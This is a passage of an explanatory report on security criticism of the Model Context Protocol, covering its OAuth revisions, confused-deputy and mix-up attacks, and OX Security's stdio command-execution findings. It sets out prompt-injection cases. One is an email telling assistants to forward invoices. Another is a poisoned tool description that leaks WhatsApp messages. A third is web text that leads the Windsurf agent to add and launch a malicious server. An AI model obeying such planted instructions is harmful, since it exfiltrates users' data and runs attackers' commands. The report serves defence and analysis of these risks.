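# How Anthropic has handled security criticism of the Model Context Protocol

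## What MCP is and what Anthropic launched in November 2024

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications, such as chat assistants and code editors, connect to outside data and tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it on 25 November 2024. The first version of the specification is numbered 2024-11-05. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Security researchers have criticised MCP for shipping without authorization (rules on who may use what), for exposing models to hidden instructions, and for starting programs on a user's machine without checks.

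MCP is a shared protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Before it, a developer who wanted an AI application to read from Slack or a company database wrote a connector for that pair alone. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could therefore take 1,000 connectors, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. The designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which had done something similar for code editors and programming languages.

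### One request, from question to answer

The host is the AI application a person uses. A server is a program that offers data or tools to AI applications, and a tool is a function that the model can call. The host creates a separate client to hold its connection to each server. For example, Visual Studio Code runs two clients when it connects to one server for the error-tracking service Sentry and another for the local file system.

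The Model Context Protocol documentation uses a weather lookup as its example. Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco:

1. The client has already asked the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returned a name (here `weather_current`), a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one list and gives the model the descriptions along with the user's question.
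3. The model reads the descriptions, picks `weather_current`, and fills in the location and the units.
4. The host routes that choice to the right client, which sends the server a call with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server looks up the weather and returns the result, in this case as plain text.
6. The host adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model writes its answer.

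The model chooses a tool based on a description that the server's developer wrote. The tool's result then adds more outside text to the model's context.

A language model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The model may treat that line as a request rather than as part of the email and, if it has a tool for sending mail, carry it out. Researchers call this prompt injection. It can affect any model that reads outside text, with or without MCP, but connecting an MCP server adds more outside text and more tools for acting on it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists failure to tell input from instructions as a separate threat.

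### The two transports

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024) defines two standard ways for a client and a server to exchange messages. In the stdio ("standard input and output") transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, writes messages to its input and reads the replies from its output. In the HTTP transport, the server runs as an independent process, typically on the web, and can handle many clients. The first version of the HTTP transport relied on Server-Sent Events, a technique for pushing messages down an open connection. The maintainers, who control changes to the specification and the official code, replaced that version in March 2025 with a more flexible design, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog.

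The two transports raise different security questions. Over stdio, the client starts the server itself, so nobody logs in, and the server normally runs with the user's permissions. The risk depends on which program the client starts and who chose it. Over HTTP, requests arrive from a network, so the server has to determine who is calling and what that caller may see.

MCP originally connected a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a local server over stdio (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). That probably explains much of what Anthropic left out at launch, since a protocol needs rules for dealing with strangers on the web but not on one person's own machine.

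### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced three components:

- the specification, with software development kits (SDKs), the official code libraries for building clients and servers
- support for local servers in the Claude Desktop app
- an open-source repository of servers, including ready-made ones for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres databases and the browser-automation tool Puppeteer

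Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP. At launch, Apollo and the payments company Block had already integrated it into their systems, and four makers of development tools (Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph) were working on integrating it. Anthropic planned to release toolkits later for running remote servers across an organisation.

Anthropic presented MCP as a way to build "secure, two-way connections" between data and AI tools. It also said its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model was "adept at quickly building MCP server implementations". Ease remains a design goal. The first design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that "servers should be extremely easy to build", and the host handles the complicated work, including security policy and consent. MCP's security therefore depends heavily on exactly what the rules require hosts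 to do.

### The security rules in the first specification

MCP launched with almost no rules on access control. "Authentication and authorization are not currently part of the core MCP specification," Anthropic wrote in Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024), adding that it was considering ways to introduce them. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. In the meantime, clients and servers could negotiate their own schemes. The maintainers added an authorization framework in March 2025.

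Anthropic addressed consent on the overview page, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), which sets out principles under four headings: user consent and control, data privacy, tool safety, and controls on sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. Under these principles, users keep control over what data they share and what actions the application takes. Tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and call for caution, and hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But the guidelines that follow begin with the caveat that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

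The concession is technically correct, because a protocol governs the messages between client and server, while users give their consent through the host. The server receives a tool's name and some arguments, which don't show whether anyone clicked "allow". Even if the message had a field for approval, a poorly designed host could fill it in automatically.

How binding the principles are depends on whether they use the words MUST or SHOULD in capitals. Anthropic adopted a convention for internet specifications set out in a 1997 document called RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that breaks one does not conform to the standard. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation. A developer may depart from it for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and the program can still conform. In MCP, the words carry these meanings only when they are in capitals.

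The "must" in the sentence on consent is in lower case. The Model Context Protocol (2024) page about tools repeats the idea in capitals, but only as a recommendation that applications SHOULD keep a "human in the loop" who can refuse any tool call. A host that runs every tool the model picks without asking anyone therefore does not violate the specification. The stdio transport has a stricter rule that a server MUST NOT write anything but valid MCP messages to its output, so printing even one stray line of text there is a violation.

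The page on tools also sets stricter requirements for servers than for clients. Servers MUST validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show inputs before sending them (to prevent data leaks), check results before the model sees them, and keep logs. This division works well enough when an honest operator's server has a bug. Against a hostile server, the stricter requirements should fall on clients, because an attacker will ignore the server's requirements and the user will be protected only by the steps recommended for clients.

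The protocol's inability to enforce consent doesn't explain why consent is only a SHOULD, because the protocol can't make a server sanitize its outputs either, and that is a MUST. A better defence is that a strict rule would force a confirmation for every harmless weather lookup and rule out agents that work unattended. Anthropic also stated on the same page that MCP does not mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. As a result, each host's developer decides how much protection users get. In the example code from the project's own client-building tutorial (Model Context Protocol, 2024), the client runs whatever tool the model selects, without confirmation. That code has been updated since launch to call a Claude model from May 2025. The tutorial's advice to "be cautious with tool permissions" appears further down, in a list of best practices.

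In the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools still states that there SHOULD be a human in the loop.

### Specification, SDK or product

When a researcher shows that an MCP setup is unsafe, the fault can lie in the specification, in an official SDK, or in a product a company built with them. For example, the first specification requires servers to guard against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious web page tricks the browser into treating the visitor's own machine as part of the attacker's site. The page can sometimes then reach a server running on that machine. To prevent this, servers using the HTTP transport MUST check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a request came from.

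When a server skips the check, who has to fix it depends on the cause. If an official SDK was supposed to perform the check and didn't, its maintainers need to patch it, and every developer who used it needs to update. If a company turned off the SDK's check, the company has to fix its own product. If Anthropic had never written the rule, a server could fully comply with the specification and still be open to attack. Fixing that would require a new version of the specification, which would have no effect until SDKs and products adopted it.

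Reference servers don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are technically products built on an SDK, but the MCP project itself publishes them as examples of how to use the protocol, and developers who copy their code also copy its faults.

Faults in code leave a public record. *The Complete Guide*, whose figures date from November 2026, counted 87 security advisories in 13 official MCP repositories between 1 January and 15 November of that year, 39 of them of high or critical severity. A permissive rule in the specification leaves much less of a record, because there is no faulty version to name and no patched version to install. This gives researchers and maintainers a reason to argue over whether a behaviour is a design flaw, which would mean changing the protocol for everyone, or expected, which would leave the work to each product's developer. The later dispute over local commands in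 the stdio transport is largely about this question.

### How far the defaults spread

Any such choice reaches everyone who uses the protocol, and adoption has been very fast. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compiled the longest consistent series, which covers monthly downloads of one SDK, the TypeScript library, from the package registry npm. The project's own announcements cover more libraries. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, put monthly SDK downloads at over 97 million, and Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* attributes that figure to Python and TypeScript together. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, reported close to half a billion a month across the "Tier 1" SDKs, the best-supported ones.

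| Month | TypeScript SDK alone | Wider monthly figure from the MCP project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 13,822 | none published |
| December 2024 | 102,851 | none published |
| December 2025 | 38.5 million | over 97 million |
| July 2026 | 202.8 million | close to 500 million |

These are all monthly figures. By July 2026, the TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion total downloads since launch. At July's rate, the TypeScript SDK would add another billion in about five months. Some accounts give about 100,000 downloads for November 2024, but *The Complete Guide*, which used to repeat that number, dropped it after failing to trace it to a primary source. Anthropic's figure for mid-2026 is a little lower than the project's. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads had recently passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of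 the year.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but other counts support the same conclusion. The project reported 10,000 active servers in December 2025, and its official registry listed 64,935 by mid-November 2026, though the two counts are not directly comparable. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January.

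Growth on this scale also makes a default harder to change. When the maintainers change a SHOULD to a MUST, every program that relied on the softer wording stops complying with the new version until somebody rewrites it. Rewriting them would have taken very little work in the week of the launch. By April 2025, the month after the maintainers published their first authorization rules, developers were downloading the TypeScript SDK 4.2 million times a month.

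## Authorization: proving who may use a server

When someone connects a chat assistant to their calendar, logging in authenticates them. The calendar company still has to determine whether the assistant may read their events, which is called authorization.

MCP handles authorization through OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user allow one program to act for them at another service without sharing a password. The authorization server checks the user's consent and issues an access token, a string that the program presents as proof of that consent. The resource server holds the data or tools and accepts the token. OAuth doesn't specify how the user logs in, so a company can use passwords, single sign-on or any other method.

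### March 2025: OAuth arrives

The launch version of the Model Context Protocol had no authorization framework. The changelog for 26 March 2025 lists a "comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1" as the first major change from that version. According to the draft text in the protocol's *Authorization*, the framework was optional and covered only the HTTP transport. A stdio server was supposed to take its credentials from settings on the user's machine.

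Critics soon objected that the framework made every MCP server act as its own authorization server. The identity company Logto pointed out in a review that a server had to issue its own token to the client even if it passed the login to a third party. *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, objected that most developers are not security experts and now had to write OAuth flows from scratch.

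Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at Okta and an editor in the OAuth working group, argued on 3 April that only the discovery rule forced the MCP server and authorization server together (Parecki, 2025, *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*). A client looked for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's address, so the two had to share that address. Parecki proposed using Protected Resource Metadata, a standard then awaiting publication. Under it, the MCP server publishes a short file naming its authorization server, which can be at any address.

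Parecki's employer, Okta, sells authorization services, so it stood to gain from this, but the technical point still holds. Parecki did not think the March rules were unworkable. PayPal had already launched an MCP server whose authorization server had no login page and redirected users to PayPal's existing one.

### June 2025: tokens for one server only

On 7 April 2025 Den Delimarsky, now a lead maintainer, opened a proposal on GitHub to rewrite the authorization framework. The maintainers published the new version on 18 June, eleven weeks after Parecki's post. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, it classifies MCP servers as resource servers and adopts Protected Resource Metadata. On the day it was published, Parecki (2025) thanked the contributors for making the text "more compatible with existing OAuth systems".

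The revision also required clients to use resource indicators, a standard known as RFC 8707. The client states which server it wants a token for, and the authorization server records that server in the token as its audience. The GitHub discussion, localden (2025), in *[RFC] Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, contains the case that motivated this, in which an unofficial Spotify server asks for access to Google Drive. The same attack on a mail service would go as follows:

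1. The user adds an attacker's note-taking server to a chat assistant. The server replies that it needs a token and names the mail company's authorization server as the place to get one.
2. The client opens the mail company's real login page. The user recognises it, logs in and approves.
3. The authorization server issues a genuine token, and the client passes it to the notes server.
4. The notes server presents the token to the mail company's own MCP server.

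Without an audience check, the mail server receives a valid, unexpired token from its own authorization server and returns the user's messages.

With the check, the client has to name the notes server in step 2. It takes the address from its own connection, so the attacker can't substitute the mail server's address. The authorization server can then refuse the request or show the user the unexpected address. If it issues a token anyway, the token's audience is the notes server. In step 4 the mail server checks the audience and rejects the request because the token was issued for a different server. The token works only at the notes server, which the attacker already controls.

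This protection depends on an authorization server that MCP's maintainers don't control. Reviewers on GitHub objected that OAuth 2.1 makes resource indicators optional and that many authorization servers ignore them. Such a server may issue a token for its usual audience. If that audience is the mail service, the mail server's check would pass, and the client can't reliably tell that this has happened. One reviewer suggested requiring the authorization server and the MCP server to share a web address by default, but another replied that this would make it harder to use outside identity providers such as Okta.

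den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* conceded that the measure was "best-effort" for the time being. The July 2026 text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, still promises the benefit only where the authorization server supports it. Requiring the client and server halves early was reasonable, since the protection starts working as soon as a provider adds its part. Users of the other providers remain exposed, probably without knowing it.

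### The best-practices guide

The June revision came with a separate guide to security best practices, which the maintainers have since extended. The guide begins with the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. Here the program is a proxy, an MCP server that connects users to another company's service and uses one fixed client ID there for all of them.

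Suppose a user has approved the proxy once, and the other company has left a cookie in the browser so it won't ask again. An attacker registers their own client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the cookie suppresses the consent screen, and the proxy sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. To prevent this, a proxy MUST keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and MUST ask for approval before forwarding anyone to the other company.

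The guide also bans token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. The other service's logs may then attribute requests to the wrong party, and anyone holding a stolen token can use the MCP server as a relay. A server that needs data from another service has to obtain a second token of its own.

The developer peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, objected that the June text banned passthrough without any standard way to get that second token. Developers used fixed credentials instead. Grafana's official server, for example, read a service account token from its configuration. When users share a token like this, the service behind the server can't tell them apart, which is one of the problems the ban was meant to solve. The November 2025 revision, published eight days after this criticism, let servers send users to a web page in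 the middle of a task. A server can use this to have users log in to another service, though it still has to manage the resulting token itself.

The guide also covered session hijacking. A server using the HTTP transport could give each client a session ID to return with every request, and anyone who obtained the ID could try to pose as that client. The maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, so the current guide only links to the old advice.

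The current guide also covers request forgery, which the new discovery steps made more likely. A client now fetches addresses that an unfamiliar server supplies, and a malicious server can supply the address of a machine inside the client's network. Clients that run on servers MUST consider this risk, but defences such as blocking private addresses are only SHOULDs. The guide is stricter about login links, since clients MUST reject any that aren't ordinary web addresses and MUST NOT open login links through a command shell.

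The guide is one of the project's tutorials and sits outside the specification, so its capitalized requirements are less binding than they look. Three of its rules also appear in the specification and bind anyone who implements MCP's authorization: the audience check, the passthrough ban, and the requirement that a proxy get consent for each client that registers itself. The other rules are better read as strong advice.

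### November 2025: how a client identifies itself

An authorization server also has to identify the program requesting access. Normally a developer registers the program with each service in advance and receives a client ID. That doesn't suit MCP, where users pair clients and servers whose developers have never dealt with each other. MCP first used dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself when it connects. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted by Willison (2025), described it as something "practically nobody actually implemented prior to MCP".

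Parecki's April post had explained that commercial services avoided this kind of registration because the registration address has to be open to everyone and it creates clients that can't be traced to a developer. As an alternative, Parecki pointed to the social network Bluesky, where a client's ID is a web address. The authorization server fetches a document from that address giving the client's name and the addresses where the server may send users back. An impostor would need control of the domain to change the document.

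On 25 November 2025, the maintainers adopted these client ID metadata documents, a standard Parecki was helping to draft. The Model Context Protocol authorization page lists them as recommended (SHOULD) and dynamic registration as optional (MAY). Dynamic registration had still been recommended in June, according to a copy of the earlier page at the MCP directory Glama. The maintainers also added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few permissions and ask for more when a task needs them, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog.

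The new method has a weakness with desktop programs, because the user is sent back to an address on their own machine after authorization. Another program on that machine can present a well-known client's web address as its own ID and collect the authorization code, while the user sees the genuine client's name. Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to display where the code will go, but only recommends an extra warning for local addresses. The method also requires the authorization server to fetch a web address chosen by an unknown party, which exposes the server to the same request forgery attacks that clients face.

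### July 2026: checking who issued the response

The revision of 28 July 2026 made six refinements to authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that none of them is new to OAuth. The most important addresses the mix-up attack. In this attack, a client starts a login with an attacker's authorization server, which forwards the user's browser to an honest one. The honest server returns an authorization code, and the client sends it to the attacker to exchange for a token. Resource indicators don't help, because the attacker intercepts the request before it reaches the honest server. The maintainers said on the Model Context Protocol blog, when announcing the release candidate, that the attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client deals with many servers.

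The remedy is for the client to record which authorization server it expects before the user leaves. The honest server puts its identifier in the response's `iss` (issuer) field, and the client checks that it matches the recorded server before redeeming the code. The maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that authorization servers "should return" the field and clients "must validate it".

The "must" has a gap, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out case by case:

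| Authorization server advertises `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | present | compares it with the recorded issuer |
| yes | absent | rejects the response |
| no | present | compares it with the recorded issuer |
| no | absent | proceeds |

In the last case the client has no protection, even if the authorization server is honest. Rejecting such responses would have cut clients off from providers that had not yet updated. The maintainers expect a later revision to make the field mandatory for authorization servers.

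Two smaller changes follow the same logic. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires clients to store their registered credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them at another. The maintainers also deprecated dynamic client registration, but they must wait at least twelve months before removing it.

### State handles and the fear of theft

The maintainers removed sessions mainly to make servers easier to run at scale. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, argued that a session had never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until the application closed. Alexander also reported a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the application never referred to the session ID.

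A server that needs to remember something now issues a handle. For example, a shop's server creates a basket and returns its ID, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. Handles appear in the conversation, unlike session IDs, which travelled in a header that the model never saw.

Security companies objected before the final text appeared. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warned that a handle could leak through a support ticket or a shared transcript, and that anyone who had it could then use it. A malicious tool could also plant a handle chosen by the attacker. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, repeated the warning in September, saying that attackers could steal a handle through prompt injection. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, said the revision eliminates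 session hijacking at the protocol level, but noted that each developer now has to build the replacement.

Alexander replied that this further exposed an old weakness, because session IDs could already be stolen. The official Python SDK's session manager matched requests to sessions by ID alone, without checking that they came from the same user. Alexander compared a handle to the ID in a Google Docs link, which is useless to anyone without permission to open the document. A server should therefore check on every call that the handle belongs to the user presenting it.

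The reply works for servers with a login. Checking the handle against the user defeats both theft and planting, because in each case the two don't match. Pik contrasts handles with sessions, which she describes as bound to the user, but that looks too generous to the old design given the Python SDK's behaviour. A server without a login, however, has no user to check, so the handle itself is the credential, as Alexander acknowledges. The advice for those servers is to make the handle impossible to guess and let it expire.

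Even for servers with a login, the written requirements for this check are weaker than the reply implies. The Model Context Protocol guide forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication but only recommends tying handles to users. Alexander's proposal describes its own advice as guidance, since the protocol has no concept of a handle and so can't enforce rules about one. The critics are right that a careless developer can now leak, through the model, something the model never saw before.

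### How many servers ask for a login

None of these revisions requires a server to have a login. Authorization is still OPTIONAL in the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 text, and HTTP implementations that support it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. A server that checks a simple fixed key can therefore still conform. Zavodchik and colleagues write that the revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1, but this is true only for those who adopt the authorization framework.

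The effect on deployed servers is harder to establish. Kale cites a scan by the internet-monitoring company Censys, which found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, but an exposed server may still reject unauthorized requests. In MCP's authorization flow, the client first sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it with a response that indicates where to get one. A scan would have to record each server's response to such a request to count the servers that allow access without a token.

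Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, argues that any server built in MCP's first year probably rests on assumptions the specification has since dropped. That is plausible given how much changed in June 2025 alone, but Dhamsania doesn't count the affected servers.

### August 2026: agents without a user present

All of this assumes that a person is present to approve access in a browser. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on 22 August, says that a growing share of callers are agents running in the cloud. Some act for a user who isn't present, and others pass narrower permissions to sub-agents. The maintainers want servers to recognise such agents through existing standards instead of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". In an April talk listed in *MCP Dev Summit* (Parecki, 2026), Parecki had similarly argued that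 MCP was reshaping OAuth and did not need to abandon it.

The plan calls for a standard path for agent identity and delegation, based on the identities that programs running in the cloud already have. It also calls for finishing and promoting Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which a client signs each request with a secret key tied to its token. localden had raised DPoP as an open question in April 2025, noting that it meant extra work for clients.

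DPoP would also close much of the gap in the mail example. The notes server would hold the token but not the client's key, so the mail server would reject the token even if the authorization server had ignored the resource indicator. This would work only if the mail company's authorization server supported DPoP and its mail server required it.

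## The trust boundary: hidden instructions and local commands

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and so need checking. OAuth provides a check between a client and a remote server, but MCP has no comparable check where a server's tool descriptions enter the model's context or where a launch command passes from a settings file to the operating system. Researchers have shown attacks across both of these boundaries. The main reply has been that hosts, developers or users must do the checking.

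### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, a server's developer hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. For example, a calculator's description could include an instruction to open a private file before every sum and copy its contents into an extra input field. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, so a malicious server can also change how the model uses a legitimate one.

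The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in spring 2025 on a setup that included a third-party server for WhatsApp. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, summarises the attack:

1. The user connects a second server, whose tool has a harmless description.
2. After the tool's second use, the server swaps in a malicious description.
3. The new description leads the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, without notice or approval.

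The authorization rules wouldn't have stopped this. The client had legitimate access to the messages, and the model misused it.

The developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", responded in April 2025 that the specification's SHOULDs on human approval ought to be treated as MUSTs. The maintainers kept the SHOULDs. Since March 2025 the specification has also included a warning for clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. For annotations, which are structured hints such as whether a tool only reads data, this is a MUST. But the rule doesn't name any step a client has to take, so it is hard to break. The model still needs the descriptions to choose a tool.

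Willison's stricter reading would have helped in the WhatsApp case only if the host displayed the full contents of each call and the user read them. It also would not prevent the swap in step 2. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities without new approval. A host could catch the swap by storing a fingerprint of each description and asking for approval again when it changes. This would not help if the description was malicious from the start and the user approved it without reading it.

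The maintainers have more work under way. The Model Context Protocol page on the project's security group lists SEP-1913, a numbered proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations to the specification, as a topic the group shares with another. These labels could help a host keep private data away from untrusted tools, provided a hostile server can't label itself trustworthy.

### Why a local server starts with a command

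A stdio client starts the server itself to get access to its input and output, so every local server needs a launch command, usually stored in a settings file as a program name and a list of arguments. The security company Cantina traced these values through the official Python and TypeScript SDKs and found that both pass them to the operating system to create a process.

The client has to start the program before it can check whether the program is an MCP server, because the check consists of sending a message and waiting for a valid reply. If the command deletes a folder, the folder is gone before the client reports a failed connection.

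Checking beforehand would mean recognising a genuine server from its launch command. That is difficult because the programs that start many servers, such as the Python interpreter or npx (a tool that downloads and runs npm packages), can also run almost anything else.

### What OX Security found

On 15 April 2026 the application-security company OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, a study of what happens when outsiders can influence that command. OX Security calls the result a systemic vulnerability that allows remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to the affected projects.

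They describe four families of attack, but their own publications disagree about the fourth. The main article lists malicious marketplace entries, while OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists stdio options hidden from the user. Counting both gives five routes:

| Route | Where it worked | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open settings page | LangFlow, LiteLLM | entered their own command while adding a server |
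| Bypassed filter | Flowise, Upsonic | got an allowed program to run a forbidden command |
| Edited settings file | Windsurf | planted text that led the AI agent to add a server |
| Hidden option | Letta AI, DocsGPT | requested stdio where the page offered only web transports |
| Marketplace entry | 9 of 11 marketplaces | submitted a harmless test server |

Such a settings page can be highly exposed, as in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet. Anyone could get a session token from one without logging in, then add a "server" whose launch command took over the machine. The researchers reported this on 11 January and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

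The attack on the code editor Windsurf began with a prompt that the user copied from an attacker's website. When Windsurf then requested the site, it received different content from what the user had seen, with instructions to add a server to the settings file. Windsurf made the edit and started the server. The researchers call this "zero-click", which is accurate only after the user has submitted the prompt. Other editors asked for at least one approval, though the user might not see what the edit contained.

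*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) reports that nine marketplaces published the test entry without a security review. GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond. The test shows that a malicious server could have been listed, but not how many people would have installed it, so the result is narrower than the word "poisoned" in the main article suggests.

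The study's main article reports ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but its table gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, leaving nine distinct numbers. The OX Security advisory corrects Jaaz's number to CVE-2026-30616, which brings the count back to ten. The advisory now also includes LangBot and Flowise, for a total of twelve, and separately lists five related CVEs reported by other researchers.

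The figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an estimate. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found about 7,000 servers on public addresses with stdio active and extrapolated from them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a critical blog, gives the exact count as 7,374, which implies a multiplier of about 27. Neither account explains the multiplier. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* rightly warns against reading 200,000 as a count of servers open to attack from the internet.

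The "150M+ downloads" figure is even less reliable. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, which is probably where the headline number came from. If so, it counts some installations twice, since FastMCP depends on the SDK.

### What Anthropic and the maintainers replied

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic declined to change the design, calling the behaviour "expected". OX made that response public. Anthropic issued no statement of its own and did not answer VentureBeat, which describes "expected" as the company's only word on the record. flyingpenguin prints a longer reply, apparently also from OX, in which Anthropic adds that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If the quotation is accurate,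 Anthropic claimed much more than that the behaviour was intended.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out the maintainers' position that the client and the server it starts may run with the same privileges, and that the SDK protects neither from the other. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so reports that one side can merely crash or hang the other over stdio are out of scope. Anyone who runs a stdio server with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves, because the transport "is not a sandbox".

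The policy's summary of stdio is sound as an account of two programs that attack each other, but it doesn't address most of OX's attacks, in which a third party chooses the launch command before there is a server. The closest thing to an answer is an argument VentureBeat sets out on Anthropic's behalf, that anyone who can write to the settings file is by definition authorized to run commands on that machine. That holds for a person editing a file on their own laptop, but not for LangFlow, where a stranger could run commands on somebody else's server by filling in a form.

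The dispute led to a change in the documentation. VentureBeat reports that nine days after OX's first contact, which would be 16 January, Anthropic updated the security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. The researchers responded, "This change didn't fix anything." By 31 March the maintainers were blunter in their own meeting notes, which Cantina quotes: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

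The fullest advice is in the Model Context Protocol guide to security best practices, which covers malicious launch commands under the heading of local server compromise. It applies to clients that offer one-click installation of local servers. Before running anything, such a client MUST:

- show the exact command, with all its arguments and without truncation
- identify the step as potentially dangerous
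- get the user's explicit approval and allow them to cancel

Running the server in a sandbox, with limited access to files and the network, is only recommended (SHOULD). The guide is a tutorial, but its consent rule carries more authority than most of its advice. Cantina reports that SEP-1024 made consent before local installation a standards-track requirement for clients, so it is part of the standard.

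The rule would help a user who clicks "install" on a marketplace entry with a suspicious command, but it covers few of OX's other attacks. In Windsurf, an AI agent edited a file, so nobody went through an installation screen. On a hosted platform, the attacker adds the server and would approve the command.

LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon and NVIDIA, like Anthropic, declined to treat the behaviour in their own MCP code as a flaw, according to the OX Security advisory. Some argued that developers who use a transport library are responsible for what they pass to it.

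### Would a central fix have worked?

OX's case against Anthropic rests on four claims:

1. The SDK runs whatever command it receives.
2. Developers predictably pass it commands from untrusted sources.
3. A change to the SDKs would protect all of them at once.
4. Whoever controls the SDKs should therefore make that change.

Nobody disputes that the SDK runs whatever it receives, but the objection is that a lot of ordinary software does too. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, gives the example of Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, which since about 2015 has read launch commands from files much like MCP's without checking what they start. Git runs scripts from a project's hooks folder, and npm runs commands that a package's author has written into the package's settings.

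Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, uses a Git flaw from 2024 to distinguish a vulnerability from normal behavior. A maliciously crafted project could write files into Git's hooks folder while a user was downloading the project. Git normally runs the files in that folder, so the vulnerability was that an outsider could put files there. By that standard, the faults were in LangFlow and Windsurf, and the SDK worked as intended.

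I don't think the comparison is a full defence, though, because some of these precedents went badly. A worm called Shai-Hulud used npm's install commands to spread through more than 795 packages in September and November 2025. Hirschberg rates npm's protection as weak and rates pnpm, a rival package manager, as stronger from version 10, so a toolmaker can evidently improve a risky default without removing the feature. Hirschberg places MCP in the middle of the range, citing the per-server approval in Claude Desktop and Cursor, but those two products provide the approval themselves, and a developer who uses the SDK doesn't get it automatically.

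The evidence that developers pass on untrusted commands is strong. Twelve CVEs in separate products, along with the five that others found, are too many to blame on a few careless teams. The researchers looked specifically for vulnerable products, so their results don't give a failure rate, but CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that few of the developers had tried to filter commands. Hirschberg also concedes that AI agents have made the problem worse. Older tools assumed that a person would review a settings file before it took effect, but an agent can now rewrite the file after reading a malicious web page.

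OX is on weaker ground in claiming that a central fix exists. It proposed four:

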